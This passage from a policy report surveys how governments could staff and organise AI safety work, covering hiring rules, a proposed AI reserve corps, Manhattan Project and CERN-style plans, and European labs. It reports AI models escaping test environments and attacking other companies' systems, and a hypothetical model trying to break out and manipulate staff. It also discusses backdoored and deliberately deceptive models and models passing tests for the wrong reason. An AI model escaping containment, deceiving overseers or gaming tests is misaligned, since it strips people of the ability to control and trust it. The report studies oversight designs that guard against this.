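| Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal hiring | Depends on the exception, but usually anyone | The exception for urgent needs allows at most 60 days in a year | The normal federal scale, with no way to share the cost |

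All three routes avoid the usual competition for federal jobs but still routinely take three to six months. Agencies have to negotiate agreements, check that the job is legal under the chosen route, and arrange practical matters such as ethics training and a laptop. Hiring managers may not know enough about AI to tell a good candidate from a bad one, especially if the candidate has no advanced degree.

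Classified work also requires a security clearance. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often more than a year. Only US citizens can get a clearance, which excludes many of the best people. Non-citizens earned 59% of the AI-related PhDs that American universities awarded in 2022.

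Owning company shares can also deter researchers from joining the government. Federal ethics rules treat shares and options as a possible conflict of interest from the day a researcher receives them, even if the researcher can't sell them yet. Researchers might therefore have to give up shares worth more than their house for six weeks of public service, which few people would do.

Suppose Ruth, an American who studies backdoors at an AI company in San Francisco, gets a call from the Energy Department on 1 March. An AI system that helps run several regional power grids is behaving oddly, and officials suspect that a foreign government planted a backdoor in it, a scenario similar to one LawAI uses. Ruth is willing to come at once, and her employer agrees.

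The Intergovernmental Personnel Act doesn't cover her because she works for a for-profit employer. The urgent-needs exception in Schedule A might get her hired within a couple of weeks, but she would have to leave after 60 days. The remaining option is to hire her as an expert. The department's lawyers would first have to conclude that she won't be doing a regular employee's job, which is difficult if the department already has people working on AI security.

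Her shares are the next obstacle. The department can classify her as a "special government employee", a status for people expected to serve no more than 130 days in a year. This loosens some of the ethics rules and lets her keep her company salary. But criminal law still bars her from working on a matter that directly affects her own finances or her employer's, so she needs a waiver if her company built the grid system or stands to replace it. Selling her shares wouldn't be enough, because the law treats her employer's interests as hers. The rules are therefore most likely to exclude the people who know the faulty system best.

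Then she applies for a clearance. She used cannabis two years ago, legally under California law, which some agencies would overlook and others would hardly tolerate. An interim clearance could save her several months, but some agencies let holders do so little with one that it's barely worth having.

At the usual pace, Ruth starts work between June and September. She sees the most restricted intelligence in September at the earliest. A French colleague who wrote the best software for finding such backdoors can't get a clearance at all.

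Each of these rules has a sensible purpose. Ruth, for example, might learn secrets about her employer's competitors and then return to her old job. But officials designed the process for ordinary appointments, and they can't complete much of it during a crisis.

These delays matter less for CAISI's permanent staff, because its mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations and some of its researchers could start without a clearance. NIST can also pay senior scientists above the normal federal limit. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an "AI Corps" in a 2024 recruiting drive, so agencies can find AI staff when they make the effort. But a number of those recruits later resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer to leave.

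### A reserve of AI experts

LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. A permanent office would recruit people like Ruth from companies, universities and non-profits, obtain their clearances and resolve their conflicts of interest before an emergency, because these steps are slow. Members would keep their ordinary jobs and practise with federal agencies perhaps twice a year, possibly alongside the big AI conferences that many of them already attend.

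In an emergency, an agency would ask the office for people with particular skills. The office would consult the White House and other agencies, choose reservists and send them to the team handling the incident. They would serve as special government employees, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists, and employers could top up their federal pay. Congress would have to settle the exact rules for a call-up. The executive branch could start a corps under Schedule A, but only Congress could authorise higher pay.

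On 1 March, Ruth would then need a phone call and a plane ticket. The corps could also stop agencies from competing for the same few experts.

It has several weaknesses:

- Employers may refuse to release people. If an AI model has caused a national emergency, its developer needs its best security researchers more than ever.
- Early paperwork can't settle every conflict of interest, since nobody knows in advance whose model will fail.
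- Non-citizens still couldn't do classified work.
- Reservists from different organisations may not work well together. Former officials told LawAI that civilian reserves are especially prone to confusion over who is in charge.
- No agency is an obvious home. NIST understands AI but has little experience of emergencies. Homeland Security has that experience, but researchers at leading AI companies told LawAI they would be less willing to work for it.

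A more basic limit is that the corps would be called up only in an emergency. If models slowly become better at deceiving their users, there may never be a clear moment to call it up. In the meantime, it wouldn't produce much new research, because its members would be busy with their ordinary jobs. LawAI accepts that preventing harm is a separate task and calls for other work on hiring people for it.

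Standby contracts would be less ambitious. If an agency already has a suitable agreement with a company or research centre, it can order work within weeks, or a month or two at most. Choosing a new contractor under the standard rules can take up to two years. Most of the personal ethics rules that would be a problem for Ruth also don't apply to contractors. This is close to the contract model that OSRD used, and it too requires the government to have enough experts of its own to judge the work. A centre with about 20 people would struggle to supervise many contractors at once.

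The government doesn't appear to have created a reserve corps. Its hurried response to the new hacking models in spring 2026 suggests that it had nothing similar then, and CAISSI's published mandate doesn't include one. Agencies may have quietly adopted some of LawAI's smaller recommendations, such as listing the AI security experts they already employ.

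## Would a Manhattan Project for AI work?

Some people who call for a Manhattan Project for AI want a crash programme to make AI safe. Others want the American government to beat China to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at every kind of mental work. Both plans would put leading researchers and their computers under government direction, but only the safety programme could succeed by showing that nobody should build AGI yet.

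### A crash programme for safety

The economist Samuel Hammond called for the safety programme in *Politico* in May 2023 and explained how it would work in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He thought ordinary rule-making would take too long, and he gave the project five jobs:

1. Get the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on shared safety rules, so that they stop racing each other.
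2. Build government data centres with no connection to outside networks, so that a powerful model can't escape onto the internet.
3. Make the companies work together on alignment, and have them train and test risky models only in secure facilities.
4. Let academics and other outsiders study the insides of large models.
5. Run computers on which agencies can train their own models, so that they don't have to trust a company with sensitive data.

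The companies would have to join. Officials at the Energy Department, or at a civilian agency such as NIST, would oversee the joint venture and begin by sorting research into three tiers. Companies could build products from existing models as before. A company that wanted to train a model slightly more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would have to disclose its plans, accept outside audits and keep the model's weights secret. The riskiest training runs could take place only in government data centres. Officials might assign tiers by the computing power each training run used, but they would have to lower the limits whenever someone found a more efficient training method.

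Limits like these go out of date quickly. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, so Hammond's original tiers would now put much of the industry's routine work under official supervision.

The fourth job Hammond proposed would bring the most new people into the field, because it would give outsiders the access and computers they lack. He wanted data centres around the country to serve as a jobs programme for interpretability, the study of how a model's internal numbers produce its behaviour. Only some of these centres would be top secret. Independent safety groups would help set the research priorities, or even run the project.

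Hammond also wanted the government to build models much more powerful than companies could yet justify commercially, including some that might be dangerous. Researchers would then learn what such models could do years before anyone sold one. They could also deliberately train models to behave badly, which he considered too risky for a private company. If a model did act against its developers, he would rather it happened in a sealed facility, where the government would at least have solid grounds to shut the project down.

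Getting ahead of the AI companies has become much more expensive. Hammond thought several billion dollars would be enough. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million and that of the Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money. But the big technology companies are estimated to spend $660 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, or about $24 billion every two weeks. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year. The same share today would be roughly $120 billion, less than a fifth of the companies' estimated spending. The government could afford to train kinds of models that companies have no reason to build, such as deliberately deceptive ones, but it could no longer outbuild the companies cheaply.

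### A race to build AGI first

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI its top recommendation (quoted in Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*).

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had made a fuller case a few months earlier in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. His case was mainly a prediction that the government would never leave superintelligence (AI much more intelligent than people) to a start-up, whatever anyone thought of government control.

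Aschenbrenner expected most people to dismiss the idea of AGI at first, as many scientists had dismissed the atomic bomb. As models improved, leading scientists, executives and officials would agree that AGI was close. A frightening demonstration, perhaps of a model that could hack critical systems, would persuade the rest. The US government would start to debate a Manhattan Project around 2026 or 2027, and the project would be under way by 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

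He didn't think the government would have to nationalise the labs. It might set up a joint venture with them and the companies that own the data centres, and deal with that venture much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing. He pointed to early 2020 as an example of how fast a government can change its mind. Within weeks, the United States went from playing down COVID-19 to shutting most of the country and spending more than 10% of GDP on its response.

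Aschenbrenner argued that companies couldn't manage alone because they can't keep out a determined foreign intelligence service and competition pushes them to cut corners on safety. He also argued that no chief executive should have sole command of what might be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that only a government could negotiate limits with other countries or enforce them.

### Has the government stepped in?

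By early December 2026 some of this had happened. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems (Daalder, *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*). At the end of September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Days later, Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of the new Super Intelligence Force. The Italian newspaper Il Giornale likened this to Roosevelt's decision to hand the bomb to the Army, and noted that Congress had again been left out (*Trump, mossa strategica*). In November, the Justice Department set up a task force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals (Engadget, 2026, *DOJ just launched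 something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*).

None of this amounts to the project Aschenbrenner described. The accord is voluntary, and the companies remain separate competitors. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force coordinates agencies and builds no AI of its own. It has 120 days to report on AI risks and on the possible effects of too much regulation (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). At its first meeting it asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk, including the control of models (RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026)). The Genesis Mission, which officials have also compared to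 the Manhattan Project, mostly applies AI to other sciences.

Aschenbrenner was therefore roughly right about when the government would become alarmed. It has not so far responded as he predicted, though his forecast runs to 2028. His account of the cause looks weaker, because the government became more involved after models had learned to hack and some had escaped, while experts still disagreed about how close AGI was. Roosevelt didn't wait for a scientific consensus either, since few physicists had seen the MAUD Committee's estimate when he approved work on the bomb. For people who want the government to act on AI, convincing a few trusted advisers may matter more than convincing the whole field.

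Governments also don't usually take over a technology just because armies need it. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that the state is only a customer for electricity, steel, explosives and computing. A reader of the post replied that advanced AI, like nuclear weapons, has one hard step that a government can watch and control. That step is enriching uranium for a bomb and training on an enormous computer cluster for AI. The reply is plausible for the newest models but less so for older ones, which become cheaper to reproduce every year.

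*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that a prediction of this kind can also help bring itself about: if officials come to see AI mainly as a contest between nations, they will act in ways that make the contest more dangerous. The US government has adopted this language, declaring on its official web page, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, that the country is in a race and intends to win it.

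### What would a central project need to be safe?

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how the government could avoid a catastrophe if it ran such a project, but takes no position on whether it should. Her answer relies heavily on rules from nuclear power, aviation and car making.

Suppose a junior engineer notices that a half-trained model is trying to break out of its test environment. Under the project's rules, she can have the training stopped at once, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. The duty officer who carries out the order has had no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the engineer sends a written explanation to the project's auditors and risk monitors. If they find the danger credible, it reaches the board and a senior official a few hours later.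 A saboteur could misuse this power only briefly, because a longer pause needs approval from more senior people.

To start again, the engineer's team has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe in a particular setting. American regulators already ask for something similar from nuclear reactor designers, who must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. The board would require a safety case before and after the main phase of training, before staff used the model in their own work, and whenever they wanted to give it more access. The board would need more than a simple majority to approve the next step.

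The board would consist of civilian experts, and Congress would make its decisions binding. Four physicists advised the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee, which considered how to use the bomb, but they weren't full members and officials could ignore their advice. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the example of the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons plants. The Senate confirms its members, and no more than three of the five can come from one party. Similar experts would be harder to find for AI, because many machine-learning researchers know little about catastrophic risk, and the project itself might already employ many of those who do.

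Staff would need other ways to raise the alarm. Technical teams would report at fixed intervals, whenever a model showed certain dangerous abilities, and whenever effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) had grown by a set amount. The companies' own policies in 2025 set that amount at between twofold and sixfold. An employee who disagreed with a decision could take the case anonymously to an independent panel through a representative. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate the chance of a catastrophe, so that the people who wanted to go ahead weren't the ones calculating the risk.

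Preventing theft is one of the main reasons for a central project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Hastings-Woodhouse cites research by the RAND Corporation, a think tank, that found companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights. She would isolate the data centres from outside networks and prepare a response to a theft in advance, since nobody can recall copied weights. Aschenbrenner would also vet researchers strictly, monitor them constantly and restrict their freedom to leave. These measures would make recruitment much harder, especially as non-citizens can't get security clearances.

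Hastings-Woodhouse would also limit how far AI could speed up the project's own research. If AI made the work 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to check it.

She accepts that a project following her rules would probably have to stop at some point, because nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a model much more capable than today's. The project would then have to tell China that it had paused, show the evidence if it could, and try to negotiate a treaty. She therefore wants a separate team to develop ways of verifying such a treaty, such as chips that won't run without a licence.

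A government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars to win a race would find it very hard to accept that outcome. But a single American project would have an advantage over the companies, because it could apply one safety standard without competing against other American labs, though it would still compete with China. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, by contrast, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was getting ahead.

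### What exactly would it build?

The Manhattan Project's engineers knew what they had to build and could test whether it worked. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, notes that about 80% of the money went to the two sites that made the uranium and plutonium, and only 4% to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. Spending that much on production made sense because the scientists could tell the factories what to produce. Alignment researchers don't yet know which method to scale up, and they still wouldn't know if they had a hundred times more money.

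Supporters can reply that the wartime programme's leaders also began without knowing which method would work, and backed several. Hastings-Woodhouse would likewise give each approach to alignment its own team. But the wartime teams could compare their results by weighing the uranium they had produced. Researchers can measure a model's capabilities much better than its alignment, so managers of a project with both aims would see clear progress on capabilities while progress on alignment was disputed. They would probably move money and people to capabilities.

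The government also lacks the people and the computers. It started the bomb project and understood the science, but neither is true of AI, as Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* observes. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, thinks it is already too late for governments to monopolise AI.

Governments might not need a monopoly. The US Defense Production Act lets the president control where scarce supplies go and require companies to accept defence contracts. By directing chips to its own project, the government could in effect stop anyone else from training a frontier model, although lawyers disagree about whether courts would allow this without a new law. Ordering researchers to stay in their jobs would be harder. The companies might also benefit. Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives asked for more state involvement in September 2026, though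 not for nationalisation. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, accused them of trying to pass their legal liabilities to the government, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026).

Any project that trains the largest models would also speed up the technology it is supposed to make safe. Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a national project could bring forward the growth in computing power for AI training by about two years. Hammond would answer that companies will build these models anyway, and that it's better to meet the dangers first in a sealed building. That is a reasonable argument for studying a dangerous model, but not for building one two years sooner. The acceleration might be smaller now that companies spend so much themselves. A government could avoid most of the problem by concentrating on evaluations, security and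 ways to verify treaties, which add less to what models can do.

### Secrecy, rivals and power

Secrecy let the Manhattan Project grow with very little scrutiny. Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt in 1942 that it would cost about $400 million and that explaining it to a congressional committee would be ruinous. It ended up costing five times that. Wellerstein argues that secrecy also hid a change of purpose. Scientists had wanted a bomb to deter Germany from using one, but officials gradually came to assume that the United States would use its bomb, and the target became Japan. Soviet spies penetrated the project deeply, and Stalin learned its secrets before most members of Congress did.

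An AI project would still need some secrecy, because a stolen model could be used at once. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* argues that the Army's secure sites gave scientists the conditions they needed. But a project can guard its weights without hiding its budget or its safety record. Hammond would keep most of his proposed data centres open to outside researchers, and Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders. Outside criticism is especially valuable for alignment, because a model can pass a test for the wrong reason and outsiders may notice this before the people who wrote the test do.

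A state project to win an AI race could provoke the rival it was meant to beat. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety warned against an AI Manhattan Project in *The Economist* (Center for AI Safety, *Dan warns against a Manhattan Project for AI*, 2025). He and two co-authors have argued elsewhere that a state that saw a rival nearing decisive superiority would try to sabotage it. According to Hastings-Woodhouse's summary, they expect spying and cyberattacks first, then open threats of war if those fail. A huge state project would be an obvious target, and its power supply would be hard to hide.

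China might feel just as threatened by private American labs, however, and unlike a government, they have no authority to offer it anything. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with other countries and promise not to attack them with it, if they give up their own projects and accept safety rules. China would have to trust the United States with an enormous advantage, so the offer would be more persuasive before either side had one. There is some basis for talks, since Trump and Xi Jinping have agreed that AI needs safety measures, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

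People who fear concentrated power disagree about whether the danger comes from companies or governments. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't own. Daalder asks why companies are allowed to build something that one of their chief executives compares to nuclear material. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the opposite view and notes that every major new technology has led to similar demands for political control.

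Aschenbrenner trusts the state more than the companies because courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American military. He also warns that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government without employees' help, since AI would be doing their jobs. The same reasoning applies to a president, who would be free of a long-standing restraint if AI replaced the officers who might refuse an illegal order. Hastings-Woodhouse lists an internal coup among the emergencies a project should plan for, but leaves the wider problem of concentrated power to others.

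A government can gain some control or a share of the profits without running the research. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that AI companies hand over half their shares to the public, according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* Kalash, in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, prefers small stakes with limited voting rights, held in a separate fund, because a government that is shareholder, customer and regulator at once has a conflict of interest. A government that built the most powerful model would have a worse conflict, since it would also decide whether its own model was safe.

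Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks comparisons with nuclear weapons are steering AI policy off course, though she finds them useful on this point. An American president alone can order a nuclear strike, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But a nuclear weapon does its damage when a government launches it, whereas a released model does harm later, when many different people misuse it. Nuclear policy has never had to deal with the public release of something so powerful and so widely useful. Controlling a few secret sites would therefore protect people from much less than it did in 1945. Gibbons wants the government to have time to address the many separate threats from AI, which a sprint would make difficult. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* adds that treating AI like a nuclear attack could revive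 the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

### Races against nobody

The scientists who urged Roosevelt to build a bomb believed that Germany was ahead. But in June 1942, when the Manhattan Project was only just beginning, German leaders decided against a full programme because they expected a bomb to come too late for the war and needed the materials for other weapons. The Manhattan Project went on to build its factories to beat Germany to a bomb, although Germany hardly had a programme.

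By late 1944 some of the scientists at Los Alamos had reason to think there was no German bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left when he learned this, but almost everyone else stayed. They had spent years on the work, and the war with Japan wasn't over. In July 1945 about 70 scientists signed Leo Szilard's petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been offered terms and refused to surrender. It didn't reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. By then the government could ignore scientists like Szilard, though it could hardly have started without them in 1939.

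Americans made a similar mistake after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. Intelligence officials predicted that the Soviets might have several hundred long-range missiles within a few years, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 a new estimate found that the Soviets had four such missiles ready, while the Americans had about forty. Analysts at the RAND Corporation had worked day and night on the threat, and the secret reports they relied on had made them more confident in the error. Officials classified the new estimate so highly that few people could learn of it.

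Intelligence services also underestimate how close rivals are. American officials had expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, and it took four years. Studying only the races that turned out to be imaginary would wrongly suggest that rivals are never close. The scientists of 1939 were also right to worry, given the evidence they had. Their worst mistake came later, when most of them kept working on the bomb after their original reason for building it had gone.

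Anyone can test the models that China's AI companies release, so the United States is not in the position it was in with Germany in 1944. It is much less clear whether the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released an impressive model in January 2025, American technology shares fell sharply and commentators spoke of another Sputnik. Later analysis suggested that the model's performance was predictable from existing trends. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Chinese data centres, electricity use and chip smuggling be tracked by an office separate from the people building AGI, who would have a motive to exaggerate the threat.

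AI researchers still have the influence physicists had in 1939, because no project could begin without them. Before moving to a secret site, they could insist on conditions such as a board with real authority, a protected way to dissent, and a regular review of whether a rival was close to succeeding. Rotblat's colleagues had no such review, so each had to decide alone whether to raise the question.

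## What other institutions have been proposed for AI?

Most other proposals would be less demanding for researchers than a move to a secret site. Some would offer them jobs in a new public laboratory. Others would pay researchers where they already work, either for part of their time or for particular results. Each plan must still specify who employs the researchers, who chooses the work, who pays, how the researchers get to study frontier models, and why good researchers would want to take part.

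### National laboratories

In June 2023, the month Britain launched its taskforce, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, proposed a national laboratory provisionally called Sentinel. The state would employ its scientists, who would work in one building under someone who had led a top AI lab. They would work out how to interpret and control the most capable models, and also try to invent kinds of AI that are easier to understand and that companies neglect. They would advise regulators too, because the institute thought nobody could write lasting rules for models whose abilities researchers were still discovering. Companies might volunteer their models at first. Later, governments that joined Sentinel could refuse to buy powerful models it hadn't evaluated.

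As a guide to the cost, TBI cited DeepMind, which had spent about £1 billion a year before merging with Google's other AI team. TBI warned that a laboratory with too little money to matter globally wasn't worth funding. Britain instead set up UK AISI, which tests most of the leading models on about a fifteenth of what DeepMind spent. Testing models costs far less than building them, so TBI seems to have set the bar too high for testing. Its warning may still be right about the part of Sentinel that Britain left out, a state laboratory that invents rival kinds of AI.

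The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes enlarging the American testing centre, then called CAISI, into "CAISI+". The new centre would have 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, then $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The staff would be federal employees hired under special rules, and Congress would ideally fund them several years at a time. They would test models, do alignment research and warn of emergencies. The director could put an assessment straight into the president's daily intelligence briefing.

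The centre would also need very secure computers. Some tests require a full copy of a model's weights, and a building that holds several companies' weights would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The memo suggests 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its 2024 models. No existing data centre could keep out a determined state, so somebody would have to design and build one that could. The memo acknowledges that without it, the centre couldn't safely hold frontier models or evaluate them properly.

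The plan relies on the same voluntary agreements as today, though it calls for the White House to study whether the centre needs a legal right to see models. The Institute for Progress would station government staff inside the companies to follow major projects and see how models are used internally. That might reduce the need to copy weights, but it would also make the testers dependent on the goodwill of the people they are watching. The memo aimed for full capacity by early 2027, but in late 2026 the centre was still on its old budget.

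Neither plan fully avoids federal pay and hiring rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research and development centre to get round them. The government pays for this kind of laboratory and an outside organisation runs it, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. Staff at these centres aren't civil servants, so they can be paid more.

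The laboratory still couldn't match salaries at the companies, where the memo says senior researchers earn at least five times the pay cap for most federal workers. It would instead offer freedom to publish and to work on basic questions, which the memo says has drawn some senior people from industry back to universities. This probably works for some researchers, but they might have to give up far more pay than the biologists in Stern's study did.

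Under the memo's proposal, the Commerce Department would set the laboratory's goals and leave its scientists to decide how to reach them. That arrangement can break down, as it did when the Energy Department tightened its oversight of similar laboratories and people complained of micromanagement. The laboratory could be a prototype with dozens of staff, costing a few tens of millions of dollars a year, or something closer in size to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million. Recent centres of this type took about 18 months to set up.

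Researchers there would mostly experiment on models that others had already trained, which is much cheaper than training new ones. The plan gives them no new right to study unreleased models. Federal agencies can borrow staff from these centres under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, so the laboratory could also supply some of the experts that LawAI wants a reserve corps to provide.

### A CERN for AI

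CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve states founded it in 1954, largely because none of them could afford the best machines alone, and it now has 25 members. Each member pays roughly in proportion to its national income but has one vote on the council, however much it pays. Each sends two delegates to the council, which appoints the director-general and approves the budget and scientific programme.

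CERN has fewer than 3,000 staff of its own, many of them engineers and technicians who build and run the accelerators. More than 10,000 visiting scientists do most of the physics. Their home universities keep paying them, so CERN doesn't have to outbid anyone for researchers. They come because it has the world's most powerful accelerator. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results.

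RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts of a "CERN for AI" and finds no consistent view of the institution's form or purpose. A shared computing centre for academics would be fairly close to CERN itself. A laboratory that built the world's most capable AI would be much more ambitious, and it would have to compete for staff with companies that own the best computers.

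Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, prefers the second. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes a growing coalition of companies and countries that would:

1. design and build highly secure chips and data centres
2. pool their safety research and agree on a plan for building more capable models
3. build AI well beyond human intelligence together
4. distribute it around the world, often in weaker versions.

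The proposed coalition would start with security, because otherwise a thief could take whatever it built. In the second step, each company's experts would try to break the other companies' models, so the best safety engineer would help more than one firm. Outside scientists could study the most advanced models under controlled conditions. By the third step, the coalition should be far enough ahead of any rival to stop and fix a problem. It would be civilian and answer to many countries, unlike a national crash programme. Brundage suggests letting randomly chosen people make some of the decisions, since they would have no company or country to favour.

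Brundage says the idea has a low "policy readiness level", and thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that companies and countries would have reason to join. His sketch doesn't settle how members would make money from their inventions, and he calls military use one of the hardest parts.

Those two gaps are hard to fill because AI, unlike particle physics, gives members a reason to withhold their research. CERN members can't sell the Higgs boson or use it in a weapon, so they lose little by sharing their findings. A better AI model could be worth billions to a company and give an army a real advantage, so a member might keep its best ideas and contribute its second-best. Brundage replies that companies may prefer a joint project to heavy regulation or nationalisation, and that countries could negotiate limits on military AI alongside it. He accepts that the United States and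 China hardly trust each other. His first two steps look more realistic than the last two, because companies could share security research and test one another's models without merging.

### Europe's attempts

European plans put more weight on catching up with the United States and China. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a shared frontier laboratory for "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI skills. They argue that the cost of using a model grows with the number of users but the cost of training it doesn't, so ten countries that each train their own model pay ten times for much the same thing. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $500 million in 2025, and that the computers for it will cost over $20 billion.

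In October 2025 the United States had AI computing power equal to about 1.08 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, while the other six G7 countries together had 79,000. Abecassis and colleagues don't expect to match American spending and would concentrate instead on promising methods that need less computing, and on reliable models for industries that can't risk errors.

They are also hopeful about recruitment, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They think good salaries, serious computing power and an inspiring purpose could "call home" many of these researchers. But the figure includes people who left home years ago and now have well-paid jobs and families in California, and it doesn't show how many would go back.

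In June 2026 it became harder to argue that countries should simply buy American models, because the US government used export controls to shut off Anthropic's Fable 5 for domestic security reasons and cut off its allies as well. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, thinks that a country which truly needs its own frontier AI must compete using methods that already work, and calls anything less "sovereignty theatre". But Leicht says that middle powers aren't set up to do this and have failed for years to get close. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes that middle powers bet on other approaches, such as AI for robots, which could pay off or leave them further behind.

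The most detailed European design is the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*. Some of the institution's programme directors would fund outside teams, as ARIA does, and in-house staff would do the work that needed secrecy or close cooperation. A board of member countries would have final control, and two expert boards would check the mission and the release of new systems. Britain, Switzerland and Canada could join. The institution would cost an estimated €30 billion to €35 billion over three years.

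The European Union (EU) has so far chosen something much smaller, a "virtual institute" called the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) says the Commission envisions it as a CERN for AI. CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research* lists €107 million for the pilot, €600 million for access to large computing centres and €75 million for networks to attract and train researchers. In October 2026, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Mistral and others made the first pledges under a scheme for companies to give researchers models, computing and other help, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*.

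RAISE helps scientists use AI, but it doesn't put many of them to work on AI safety. In the Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma*, Max Reddel argues that the strategy behind RAISE tries to do too many things at once. He wants Europe to choose between computing power for academics, an agency that funds bold research, and a frontier AI laboratory.

On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg announced something closer to a laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative, with the European Commission's support. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* explains that a non-profit company will hire the researchers, choose the projects and share out the computing power. A public consortium will own the company, and an advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs will help choose its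 leaders. The initiative should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

The founders value the first phase at more than €1 billion, about a thirtieth of what the Centre for Future Generations wanted. Not all of it is cash. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD, have promised €800 million over five years in a mixture of money, computing and engineers' time. The countries are considering 100 million hours a year on graphics processors. Since a year has 8,760 hours, that equals

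100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400 processors running day and night.

xAI's Colossus cluster already had 200,000 in 2025. There is also reason to be careful with European totals. Warso (2026), in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*, shows that the Commission announced €1 billion a year for AI in 2018 and presented much the same sum as a new milestone in 2026.

The new laboratory will study models of the physical world, new training methods and tools for science, but alignment isn't among its announced priorities. A smaller project may matter more for safety research. In September 2026 Canada promised up to C$150 million and Germany up to €100 million to LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026), the money will pay for staff, computers and a German office.

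LawZero wants to build an AI that predicts and explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* describes how this AI could help supervise AI agents that act on their own. LawZero employs its own researchers and sets its own agenda. Because it is building its own system, it depends less on companies for access. Bengio's reputation should help it recruit. The risk is that two governments are putting a lot of money into one scientist's idea.

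### Expert panels

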